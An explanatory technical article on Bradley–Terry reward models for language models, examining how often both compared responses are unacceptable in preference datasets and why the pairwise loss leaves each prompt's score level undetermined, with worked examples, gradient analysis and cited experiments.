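# What Bradley–Terry reward models learn from comparisons between two unacceptable responses

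## What is a Bradley–Terry reward model, and how common are pairs of two bad answers?

A reward model is a neural network that scores answers written by a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People can't grade every answer a chatbot produces, so developers have them judge a sample, train the network to predict those judgements, and use it to score the rest. In the Bradley–Terry design, named after a statistical model for ranking by pairwise comparison, people read two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer, rather than grading each answer on its own.

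Sometimes both answers are bad. If the annotator must still choose one, the label shows which answer was less bad, but not how bad either was. Developers then use the scores for decisions where the missing information could matter a lot, such as whether to show an answer to a user at all.

A prompt, *x*, is the text a user sends, together with any earlier turns of the conversation. A response, *y*, is one answer to the prompt. A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected.

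Suppose a user asks how long they have to appeal a fine. Response A gives the correct answer, 28 days. Response C gives 35 days, and according to response D, there is no deadline. Someone who relies on C and appeals in the fifth week is too late, while someone who relies on D may put off appealing for months. Both answers are unacceptable, but C is less bad because the user at least learns that there is a deadline. C against D is a both-bad pair, meaning that both responses are unacceptable by the standard in force, which may be a company's written guidelines or a voter's own unwritten standard. A against C is a mixed pair, since only A is acceptable.

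### From comparisons to scores

The formula is much older than language models. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo in 1929, with Bradley and Terry formalising it in 1952. In its sporting form every player has a strength, and a player's chance of winning is their own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, so a player twice as strong as the opponent wins two games in three. Take the logarithm of each strength and call it a score, and the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores. A reward model puts responses in the place of players:

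$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of response *y* to prompt *x*, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. The score gap is the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means that people should prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%.

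A league table needs one number for each player. Responses are too many and too new for that, so a network computes the score from the text. For the chatbot Llama 2, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, started from a copy of the chat model itself and replaced the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs a single number. They then trained it with the standard loss, which for a chosen response *y*<sub>c</sub> and a rejected response *y*<sub>r</sub> is

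$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Training adjusts the network to make this loss small on average. When the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 higher than the rejected one, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 lower. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt (a prompt offset) doesn't change it.

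Developers put the scores to four main uses:

- In best-of-*n*, the system samples *n* responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score.
- In reinforcement learning, further training pushes the language model towards responses that score higher.
- In data filtering, developers score a stock of responses and keep the best for later training.
- In accepting or refusing an answer, the system returns a response only if its score clears a cutoff. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, describe a customer-service chatbot that passes the query to a human agent when no candidate is good enough.

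### When both answers are unsafe

An answer can be unacceptable because it is unsafe, factually wrong, or useless, as when a model repeats the question or produces a string of symbols. Pairs of two unsafe answers are by far the best counted, because people who build safety datasets often label each response as safe or unsafe in addition to comparing the two.

The most direct count is by now history. Touvron and colleagues asked annotators to write prompts that might draw an unsafe answer out of the model, working from a list of risk categories (crime, hateful or harmful activity, unqualified medical, financial or legal advice) and a list of tactics such as role play, false premises and deliberate misspelling. Two variants of the model each answered, at varying settings of randomness. The annotator had to pick one response, following safety guidelines, and then grade the preference on four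 steps from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better/unsure". There was no way to reject both. In the safety data the annotation also recorded which of the responses were safe, and the pairs came out as follows:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 18% |
| Safe | Safe | 47% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 35% |

The table has no row for pairs in which the annotator chose an unsafe response over a safe one because Touvron and colleagues excluded them, believing that people will also prefer the safer response. The 35% is therefore a share of the pairs they kept, and it would be somewhat lower as a share of all pairs collected. Among the kept pairs that contained an unsafe response, about two-thirds (35 of every 53) had no safe response.

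The share of pairs with two unsafe responses is also higher than chance would produce. In the table, 44% of individual responses were unsafe, and if they had been spread randomly across the pairs, about 19% of pairs would have contained two. The omitted pairs can't account for the difference. Even if there had been as many of them as safe-over-unsafe pairs, chance would give 20% and the actual share would be 30%. A prompt that someone wrote to provoke a bad answer tends to provoke two, so both-bad pairs are concentrated on the prompts that a model handles worst.

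*BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset, counts single question-and-answer items. Crowdworkers marked about 55% of the items in its larger version as unsafe. If items were paired at random, both would be unsafe in about 31% of pairs, and clustering of unsafe items would raise that share.

Newer figures vary much more. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used the language model GPT-4o-mini to check responses in two popular datasets against one policy covering dangerous content, hate speech, sexual material and harassment. In 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, it judged 82.2% of the *chosen* responses unsafe. The chosen response is the one labeled safer, so if the labels and the judge agree, the rejected response in those pairs was unsafe too. In 49,388 single-turn pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset released by the AI company Anthropic, it judged 87.2% of the *rejected*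 responses safe, so both responses were unsafe in at most 12.8% of pairs. A single machine judge can be wrong about many individual responses, but its errors could hardly account for a difference this large. How often both answers are unsafe depends mostly on how the dataset's makers gathered their prompts and what they asked annotators to compare.

### Useless answers and wrong ones

The low figure for HH-RLHF also obscures how often the winning response in its harmlessness data was unacceptable. Anthropic collected one part of the dataset for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. For the harmlessness part, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and then chose the more harmful of two responses, considering nothing else. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) hand-classified 4,200 of the winning (less harmful) responses, a random tenth of the total.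 Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 43.7% were harmful and had won because the alternative was worse. The remaining 44.5% were harmless only because the model produced nonsense, did not understand, or repeated the query.

So 88% of the winners fell short of what the dataset's makers wanted. The 43.7% that were harmful belong to both-bad pairs almost by definition. This is less certain for the 44.5% that were useless, because Chehbouni and colleagues sorted only the winners, and a useless answer may occasionally have beaten a good one. Presumably it usually beat a harmful one. Such a pair is still both-bad, but one response fails on usefulness and the other on safety, so a count of unsafe responses alone would miss it.

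There is little evidence on how common these pairs are when the failure is a factual error, as in the appeal example. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest thing to a count. Its annotators had six grades of preference and a seventh option, "Neither response is valid", for cases where both responses are so bad that picking a winner is pointless. The guidelines reserve this option for egregious failures, where neither response follows the instructions or gives a correct answer. In their example, a user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. One response gives 8 pm and the other 10 pm, but the correct answer is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving time. Under these rules, the comparison of C and D in the appeal example would also be labeled "Neither response is valid".

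It is unclear how often annotators rejected both responses. Three to five people judged each pair, and Wang and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of samples had fewer than three usable judgements, either because annotators skipped the task or because they rejected both responses. In the other samples, at most two of five annotators can have rejected both. This suggests that such votes were rare, but a rule that restricts them to egregious cases would make them rare anyway. In the successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) offered the same option on prompts that included science and programming, but they removed every sample in which even one annotator had used it, so we can't tell from the 40,476 published samples how often that happened. Both datasets exclude unsafe material, so a vote against both responses means that they were wrong or useless.

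### "Both are bad" as a vote

The largest numbers come from public voting sites. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed about 1.8 million of these votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. "Both are bad" received 17.0% of the votes and ties received 18.7%. The monthly both-bad share ranged from 13.8% to 20.6%. These were ordinary requests from members of the public who had not been told to provoke the models, so both-bad pairs clearly occur outside safety testing too. The public log doesn't show what was wrong with the answers, because it contains no prompt or answer text. A vote rejecting two answers with false deadlines is recorded the same way as a vote rejecting two pointless refusals.

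The both-bad share rose from 19.4% to 20.6% over those sixteen months, even though the models improved so much that an average one at the end would have been expected to score about 78% against an average one from the start. Voters had become harder to satisfy at roughly the pace at which the models improved. Chen and colleagues treat a both-bad vote as a sign that even the better answer fell below the voter's threshold. To see whether that threshold had moved, they compared votes on the same two unchanged models at different dates. Within such pairs, the both-bad share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. For fourteen pairs that met often in both years, it went from 15.5% to 23.3%, rising in every pair. The increase remained after controlling for the language and difficulty of prompts, and it also appeared within the same voters over time.

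It is less clear whether that has continued. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports that 129 of 1,291 counted votes (10%) were "both are bad" in a small arena that ran for four days at the language-modelling conference COLM and online. That share is lower than any in the Chatbot Arena series, but it is weak evidence of a trend because the voters were different and the organisers had discarded 394 other votes, mostly because they suspected the voter had not read the answers.

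Such sites now commonly offer a "both bad" option. LMArena (2025) lists it among the four outcomes in a release of 140,000 conversations, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a platform where users choose between left, right, "both good" and "both bad".

On these sites, people who vote that both answers are bad don't record which one was less bad. Llama 2's annotators had no both-bad option, and each of their pairs of unsafe answers went into the data with a winner. If Chatbot Arena had also forced a choice, about one in six of its comparisons would have been a pair of bad answers with a recorded winner, and a label for C over D would have looked the same as a label for A over C.

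## What does the loss take from a pair in which both answers are bad?

Because the loss depends only on the score gap, two reward models can give C and D very different scores and still fit the label equally well, as long as the gap is the same.

### Why the score level drops out

Take any reward model *r* and build a second one, *r*′, by adding a prompt offset *c*(*x*), which can differ from prompt to prompt. For a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt,

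$$r'(x,y_c) - r'(x,y_r) = \big(r(x,y_c) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_r) + c(x)\big) = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$$

If two reward models differ only by an offset that depends on the prompt, the offset cancels when one response's score is subtracted from the other's. Both models therefore have the same loss on every possible pair, and collecting more such pairs doesn't help to choose between them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train language models on preference pairs without a separate reward model, treats two such reward functions as equivalent and describes the ambiguity as well known. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep-learning theory, gives the same proof and adds that the zero point of the scores is arbitrary for each prompt.

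Here are two reward models that score the wrong answers about the appeal deadline:

| | Score of C | Score of D | Gap | Probability that people prefer C | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | −4 | −5 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| Second model | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |

Someone who saw only the first model's scores might conclude that both answers are terrible, and someone who saw only the second's that both are excellent. The training data support neither conclusion. The usual test of a reward model wouldn't reveal the difference either, since Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, point out that an offset also leaves the ranking within each prompt and the accuracy on held-out pairs unchanged. (A model trained to reproduce ratings has no such freedom. If raters gave C a 1 and D a 0, scores of 6 and 5 would be badly off.)

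When the Bradley–Terry model is used to rate players, the scores are also ambiguous, but only by a single constant. Adding 100 to every player's score changes no prediction, and Fang and colleagues list the usual conventions for fixing the constant, such as making all the scores sum to zero or setting one player's score to zero. A reward model has a separate free constant for every prompt, because annotators normally compare only answers to the same prompt. With 50,000 prompts there are 50,000 free constants, and fixing one doesn't fix the others.

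Ignoring the level can be an advantage. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed ratings made up of a part that depends on the response and an arbitrary part that depends only on the prompt. Learning from differences within a prompt removes the arbitrary part and the bias it can cause, although in linear models it may also make the estimates noisier. Lee and colleagues call the prompt-only part a nuisance, which is fair if the aim is to pick the best available answer. But we need that part to find out whether any answer is good enough, because if a rater gave low marks to both C and D, it would contain most of the evidence that both were bad.

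### The push on each score

Write *d* for the gap between C and D, so that the loss is −log σ(*d*). Its derivatives with respect to the two scores are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_C} = -\big(1-\sigma(d)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_D} = +\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

Training moves each score in the direction that lowers the loss. In both models above, *d* is 1 and 1 − σ(*d*) is 0.269, so C's score rises and D's falls by 0.269 times the step size. With a step size of 1, the first model's scores go from −4 and −5 to −3.731 and −5.269, and the second model's go from 6 and 5 to 6.269 and 4.731. The gap widens to 1.538 in both, while the mean stays at −4.5 in the first and 5.5 in the second. If the scores can move independently, the mean stays fixed for any gap, step size, or number of updates on the pair, because the two derivatives always sum to zero. A network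 computes all its scores from shared weights, so a real update can also shift the mean.

The loss pushes the two scores apart most strongly when the model has the pair in the wrong order. The size of the gradient is 0.881 if C scores 2 lower than D, 0.5 if they are level, 0.119 if C is 2 ahead and 0.018 if C is 4 ahead. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so whether C is a good answer has no effect.

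Now suppose that response B also gives the correct 28 days, but only after three paragraphs on the history of the court. People prefer A to B, though both are acceptable. If A currently scores 1 higher than B, the loss pushes A up and B down by 0.269 each. That is exactly as much as it pushes C up and D down, even though B is acceptable and D could make the user lose the appeal. For a given gap in scores, the pushes are the same size whether both answers are good, both are bad, or one is good and the other bad.

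### What the data tell us about A

We can draw the comparisons for a prompt as a graph, with a point for each response and a line between any two that someone has compared. The graph is connected if we can get from any point to any other along the lines. Fang and colleagues state the classical result that in a connected graph, the preference probabilities determine all the scores, up to a single constant added to every score. If the graph is in separate pieces, each piece has its own free constant.

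When annotators have compared only C and D, the data don't constrain A's score. If C scores −4 and D scores −5, a score of 3 for A fits the data exactly as well as −40, which would put the only correct answer far below both wrong ones. No number of additional labels on C and D would change this.

A single comparison between A and C links A's score to those of both C and D. Suppose people prefer A to C 88% of the time, a score gap of 2, and C to D 73% of the time, a gap of 1. The gaps add, so A scores 3 higher than D, and the model predicts that 95% of people would choose A over D, even if nobody has compared the two. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) proves that in any model where the probability depends on a score difference, two of the three probabilities determine the third.

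People may not choose this way. If they chose A over D only 88% of the time, the three gaps would have to be 2, 1 and 2, and no set of scores has those gaps. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that a perfect fit is possible exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that when they don't, training finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the real ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

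Even a perfect fit doesn't determine the shared constant. A, C and D could score 5, 3 and 2, or −5, −7 and −8. The two labels, A over C and C over D, rank the answers but don't show whether all three are acceptable, only A is, or none are.

Most preference datasets lack even the one linking comparison. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) notes that a dataset with *N* responses typically contains *N*/2 comparisons, so each response is compared only once. By contrast, Chatbot Arena, which ranks whole models rather than single answers, had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models when the paper was written, an average of more than 26,000 per model. A typical preference dataset is therefore a huge collection of separate two-point graphs. If a prompt's only pair is a both-bad pair, the dataset contains no acceptable answer to that prompt,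 and the prompt's comparisons can't show where one should score relative to the bad answers.

### One label gives a direction but no size

So far the example has assumed that we know how often people prefer one answer to another, but an annotator supplies only a choice. Suppose one annotator compares C with D and chooses C. The loss on this label is 0.313 at a gap of 1, 0.049 at a gap of 3, and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. Every increase in the gap lowers the loss, so if nothing restrains the scores, the best gap is infinite. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes this to the loss itself, which treats each label as if the chosen response were certain to win. No finite gap makes a win certain, and the annotator may have preferred C only slightly.

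Fang and colleagues credit Ford with showing in 1957 that finite best-fitting scores exist only if the results are strongly connected, meaning that however you divide the players into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other. C and D fail this condition because D has never beaten C. Adding a win for A over C doesn't help, because A is then unbeaten. With one label for each of these two pairs, the order of the three answers is clear, but the best-fitting scores have no finite gaps between them.

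A penalty on large values or a Bayesian prior makes the best gap finite, but the size of that gap then depends heavily on the penalty or prior. Suppose we add λ/2 times the squared gap to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best gap *d* now satisfies 1 − σ(*d*) = λ*d*. It is about 1.6 for λ = 0.1 and about 3.4 for λ = 0.01, so the developer's choice of λ can double the gap even when the annotator's choice stays the same.

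Repeated labels bring in real information about size. If *k* out of *n* annotators choose C, the loss is lowest where σ(*d*) = *k*/*n*, which gives

$$d = \log\frac{k}{n-k}$$

Seven votes out of ten give a gap of 0.85, and nine out of ten give 2.20. A unanimous vote still gives an infinite gap, so collecting more votes helps only if somebody disagrees. Measuring a gap precisely also takes many votes. If annotators vote independently, the standard error on the 0.85 is about 0.69 with ten of them and still about 0.22 with a hundred. Few datasets have close to that many votes per comparison. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the share of annotators who prefer a response as the training target instead of an all-or-nothing label, which requires at least two judgements for each response. In one of its four datasets, most comparisons had only one annotator.

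Asking the same person twice also helps. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of chatbot responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same side again 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". If we treat the two sessions as independent draws and count every change as a reversal, even a change to "about the same", those rates correspond to gaps of about 1.7 and 0.9. This is a rough conversion from ten people's answers, but it suggests that people are more consistent when they state a stronger preference. A single label can also be unreliable, since about four in ten of the slight preferences changed within three days.

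But even if the gap is measured perfectly, we can't infer from it how much worse D is for the user. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry formula by assuming that each annotator sees a response's true value plus a personal bias, and that the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution. Under that assumption, the unit of the score is the spread of opinion among annotators. Suppose response E gives a deadline of 36 days. Annotators who know the rule might choose C's 35 days over E's 36 almost every time because it is closer to the truth. That would make the gap large, although a user who relied on either date would appeal too late. The same annotators might split over C and D if some of them thought nobody would believe there was no deadline. The gap would then be small, even though the consequences for a user who did believe it are much worse.

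### What changes when a network computes the scores

In practice, reward models learn finite gaps from single labels and score answers that nobody has compared with anything. They can do this because the network computes every score from the text, so similar texts get similar scores.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) describes how much of the classical theory survives in this setting. Scores are still determined only up to a shift, and comparing two responses' scores is meaningful only if similar comparisons in the training data connect the responses. If annotators compared poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no grounds for comparing a poem's score with a program's. The network adds a looser link through similarity. When *a* beats *b* and *c* resembles *b*, the network will tend to score *a* above *c* as well.

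This loosens both of the limits in the appeal example. The data may contain only one label on C and D, but they may also contain hundreds of pairs on other prompts that compare a wrong deadline with a denial that any deadline exists. These similar pairs act as repeated labels. If the wrong deadline won 73% of them, a network that can't tell the winning cases from the losing ones minimizes the loss with a gap of about 1. And if true answers regularly beat false ones on other prompts, the network will probably score A above C and D without having seen A. This is still a guess from other prompts, though, and it could easily be wrong on an unusual prompt with few similar pairs.

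Kaufmann and colleagues tested how well the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss recovers the size of the gap between two items. They made artificial items with known values, simulated choices between them, and trained a small network on those choices. The network's gaps correlated clearly with the true differences in every setting, so it had learned something about preference strength from choices alone, but it could have learned more. Their own method also used simulated response times, on the theory that people decide faster when the preference is strong, and it matched the ordinary loss with 61–83% of the data. Real annotators are messier than simulated ones, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that strength information learned indirectly can be weak and noisy.

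### Which flaw is worse

It is easiest to see what C over D does teach in a stripped-down reward model, whose score is a weighted sum of a few features of the response. Sun and colleagues trace this version to work by Springall in 1973. Training it amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. Two features are enough for the appeal example:

| Response | Makes a false claim about the deadline | Tells the user that a deadline exists |
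|---|---|---|
| A (28 days) | 0 | 1 |
| C (35 days) | 1 | 1 |
| D (no deadline) | 1 | 0 |

C and D both make a false claim, so their difference on the first feature is 0 and its weight doesn't change. They differ by 1 on the second feature, so its weight goes up. The model learns that hiding the deadline is worse than getting the date wrong, but it learns nothing about how much to penalize a false claim. To learn that, it needs a pair such as A over C, which differs on the first feature and matches on the second. A large network has no such explicit list of features, but the principle is similar, because it learns from the ways in which the two responses differ. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns of a related problem in choosing pairs. If every rejected response is obviously bad, a model may learn coarse preferences but not subtle truthfulness.

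Mixed pairs are a poor substitute for the comparison between C and D. Suppose that annotators label A over C once and A over D once. Both wrong answers then score below A, but their order depends on which is further below, and a single label per pair doesn't determine that. The network would have to infer the order from other prompts, whereas one label comparing C and D gives it directly. If a chatbot produces only those two answers, their order determines whether the user learns that there is a deadline.

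## If the loss leaves each prompt's score level free, what sets it?

A trained reward model still outputs one number for C and another for D, so something other than the comparison between them must set their average. That average depends partly on where the weights happened to start and partly on the effects of training on other prompts. Some developers also add a term to the loss that sets the average directly.

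### Features that cancel

Take the stripped-down reward model from the appeal example, whose score is a weighted sum of features, and add a feature that is 1 if the prompt is a legal question and 0 otherwise. Write φ(*x*, *y*) for the list of feature values, *w* for the weights and *d* for the score gap. The gradient on a pair is then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = -\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\big(\varphi(x,y_c)-\varphi(x,y_r)\big)$$

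The new feature is 1 for both C and D, so its difference is 0 and its weight gets no gradient. The same is true of every other pair, because both responses always answer the same prompt. If the weight starts at 0.3, it will still be 0.3 after a million pairs, and every answer to a legal question will score 0.3 higher. If it starts at −2, they will all score 2 lower. Only weight decay can change it. This common setting shrinks all weights slightly at each step and would slowly take this one to zero.

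The rest of the level comes from features of the responses. Suppose the model has learned a weight of −2 for making a false claim and +1 for telling the user that a deadline exists, and that the legal-question weight is 0. A then scores 1, C scores −1 and D scores −2. The average of C and D is low because people preferred true answers to false ones on other prompts. Without such mixed pairs, the weight for false claims would have stayed at its initial value. If that value were 0, C would score 1, the same as A.

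### What spills over from other prompts

A language model reads the prompt and the response as one text, so it computes the score from features that mix the two rather than from separate prompt features. These mixed features usually differ between the two responses in a pair, so their weights get a gradient, and the learned weights apply to every other prompt as well. Sun and colleagues compare this to how sports analysts estimate a new team's strength from its composition or funding before it has played much.

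Suppose people prefer a courteous answer about bus times to a curt one, and training raises the weight on courtesy by 0.5. C and D, two wrong answers about a legal deadline, are both courteous, so the preference about bus times raises both of their scores by 0.5. The gap between them hasn't changed, so training on a label that compares C and D won't undo the rise.

The general version needs one more symbol. Let *g*(*x*, *y*) be the gradient of a response's score with respect to all the network's weights. After a small step of size ε on a pair with prompt *x*, the score of any response *y*′ to any prompt *x*′ changes by about

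$$\Delta r(x',y') \approx \varepsilon\,\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\; g(x',y')\cdot\big(g(x,y_c)-g(x,y_r)\big)$$

An answer's score therefore rises if the network treats it as more like the chosen response than the rejected one, whatever prompt it belongs to. The formula also applies to the pair itself. The average score of the pair moves by

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\big(\lVert g(x,y_c)\rVert^2-\lVert g(x,y_r)\rVert^2\big)$$

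which is zero only if the two gradients are equally long. An update on C and D can thus shift their shared level up or down, and nothing ties the direction to whether either answer is acceptable.

It is not obvious why this should produce anything like a common scale. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) speculatively suggest two reasons. Preference datasets usually have many prompts and few responses to each, which may push the network towards a single scale because that helps it generalise. Some responses, such as refusals to answer, may also get low scores whatever the prompt, which would give different prompts a shared low point. The second reason is less convincing for safety data, where a refusal is often the right answer.

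### An offset that sticks to a format

Because the network processes the prompt and response together, it may not learn an offset that depends only on the prompt. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a dataset in which every request for an academic paper comes with academic papers as responses. A bonus for the request and a bonus for the format would fit such data equally well. They argue that the network tends to learn a joint bonus for the request and format, because a term that depends only on the prompt is hard for it to learn.

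This joint bonus cancels within the training pairs, just as a prompt offset does. It stops cancelling when someone asks for a short brief and one of the candidates is an academic paper. Then only one response gets the bonus, which can change which answer wins.

To test this, Wang, Shi and colleagues built a dataset of 50,000 prompt-response pairs covering 20 formats and used it to train a reward model from Llama 2. With the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, the model gave technology articles far higher scores than other formats. When one prompt asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, the model scored a technology article (−3.01) higher than an actual advertisement (−3.15).

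The proposed remedy adds a second output, computed from the prompt alone, that learns to predict the average score of responses to that prompt. Reinforcement learning then uses the score minus this prediction. In the advertising example, the retrained model ranked the advertisement first, at −4.19 against −5.76. Its accuracy on the chat part of a reward-model benchmark fell from 89.7% to 74.0%, but a version that also corrected for answer length scored between 85.9% and 90.5%, depending on its settings.

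In proposing this remedy, Wang, Shi and colleagues also assume that average scores should be about the same for different kinds of prompts once the bias is gone. That is reasonable if the kinds differ only in format. But if every answer to the appeal question is wrong, its average score should be lower than that of a prompt with good answers. Subtracting the average would remove this difference along with the bias.

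Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested more directly how much of the level depends on the prompt alone. They scored one polite stock reply under every prompt in the validation part of HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses that people rated for helpfulness. If a model added a large offset for each prompt regardless of the response, the stock reply would score high on the same prompts as the real responses. The correlation between the stock reply's scores and the real responses' scores was 0.26, 0.34 and 0.40 for three reward models trained on pairs, and −0.30, −0.01 and 0.18 for three trained on ratings. The pair-trained models therefore seem to have a modest prompt-only component, which fits the idea that most of the level depends on prompt and response jointly.

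Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, argue that training on the gap between chosen and rejected responses leads reward models to overlook the prompt, so that they may generalise poorly to unfamiliar pairs. The six models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested don't ignore it. When they attached a response to a random wrong prompt, its score fell by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations on average. When they compared the right prompt with four wrong ones, the right one gave the highest score for 88% to 99% of responses, compared with 20% by chance. Even a model that ignored the prompt would have a different score level for each one, because people answer a legal question and a request for a poem with very different texts.

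### Pulling every pair towards zero

Developers can also choose the level themselves. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, needed to do this because they were combining several reward models by taking, for example, the lowest score that any of them gave. If one model's offset for a prompt is 10 below the others', the lowest score will nearly always be that model's, and the others might as well not be there. They therefore added a centering penalty, which in loss form is

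$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y_c)+r(x,y_r)\big)^2$$

with a small positive weight η. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, for a library that developers use to train language models, describes the same term as an option that is off by default, with a weight of 0.01 in its example. The documentation also mentions a simpler practice, which is to subtract the model's overall average score after training. That shifts all prompts by the same amount and leaves the differences between them alone, whereas the penalty acts on each pair separately.

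The penalty depends only on the sum of the two scores, so if the scores can move freely, training can bring it to zero without changing the gap between them. Its gradient is the same for both scores, 2η times their sum. Take the reward model from earlier that scored C at −4 and D at −5. With η = 0.01 and a step size of 1, the penalty raises each score by 0.18 in the first update. The average moves 4% closer to zero with each update, so it halves after about 17. The other model, which scored the same answers at 6 and 5, has its average fall toward zero at the same rate, so both models end up with the same scores.

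Unfortunately, so do good answers. Suppose another user asks when the library opens on Saturday. Response F gives the correct time, and response G gives it too, but only after a long preamble. If the score gap is 1 in both pairs, the penalty pulls them to the same place:

| Pair | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| C over D (both wrong) | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| F over G (both correct) | +0.5 | −0.5 |

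C now outscores G by 1, even though C would make the user miss the appeal and G is correct. Read as an ordinary Bradley–Terry prediction, this gap would mean that 73% of people prefer the wrong deadline to the right opening time. The penalty sets a definite score level for each prompt, but this relies on the assumption that every pair is of average quality.

A mixed pair on the same prompt helps. Suppose the data also contain a comparison of A with C, with a gap of 2. A, C and D must now score *t*, *t* − 2 and *t* − 3 for some *t*, and the two penalty terms add up to

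$$\eta\big[(2t-2)^2+(2t-5)^2\big]$$

This is smallest at *t* = 1.75, which puts A at 1.75, C at −0.25 and D at −1.25. C has dropped below zero because the data now include a better answer to the same prompt. But the penalty still depends only on which answers annotators happened to compare. If they had compared C with something worse than D instead of with D, C would have scored higher.

In a real network the scores can't move freely, so the penalty competes with what the network has learned from other prompts. If the network has learned that false claims are bad, C and D will tend to score low, and the penalty will push their scores back up. A larger η will remove more of this useful information.

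### Can anyone predict the level?

Hasanaliyev and colleagues tested whether the levels in trained models can be predicted from the prompt, which would be impossible if they were random. They took 4,000 prompts, split equally among general chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding, and had five language models answer each prompt 32 times. Three reward models, all trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, scored the answers. For each language model, they fitted a linear formula that predicted a prompt's average score from an embedding of the prompt (a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning), using half the prompts for fitting and half for testing.

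For one of the reward models, OpenAssistant-RM, the formula explained 46% to 59% of the variance in average scores on new prompts, depending on which language model wrote the answers. Some of this came from distinguishing coding prompts from chat prompts, but within a category the formula still explained 19% to 50% of the variance.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted a similar formula for their six models on HelpSteer2, but it explained only 7% to 31%. They caution against comparing the figures directly because their averages are much noisier, with two responses per prompt instead of 32.

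But a predictable level can still be wrong, as it would be if a reward model took 3 points off every answer to a legal question. The language models' answers also vary in quality from prompt to prompt, and the formula can't separate that variation from such an offset. Hasanaliyev and colleagues used the predictions to send each prompt to the most suitable language model, with good results. Those results don't show that the levels are right either, because an offset cancels when we compare several models on the same prompt.

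### Does the level track quality?

That requires human ratings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski first asked how much scores vary between prompts at all. Their measure, the between-prompt variance share, is near 0 if responses to the same prompt are no more alike in score than responses to different prompts, and 1 if all responses to a prompt get the same score. They computed it for the human ratings as well, on HelpSteer2 and on the older HelpSteer, where each prompt has four responses:

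| Scores from | Trained on | Share on HelpSteer2 | Share on HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Pairs | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Pairs | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | Pairs | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Ratings | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Ratings | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Human raters | – | −0.01 | 0.26 |

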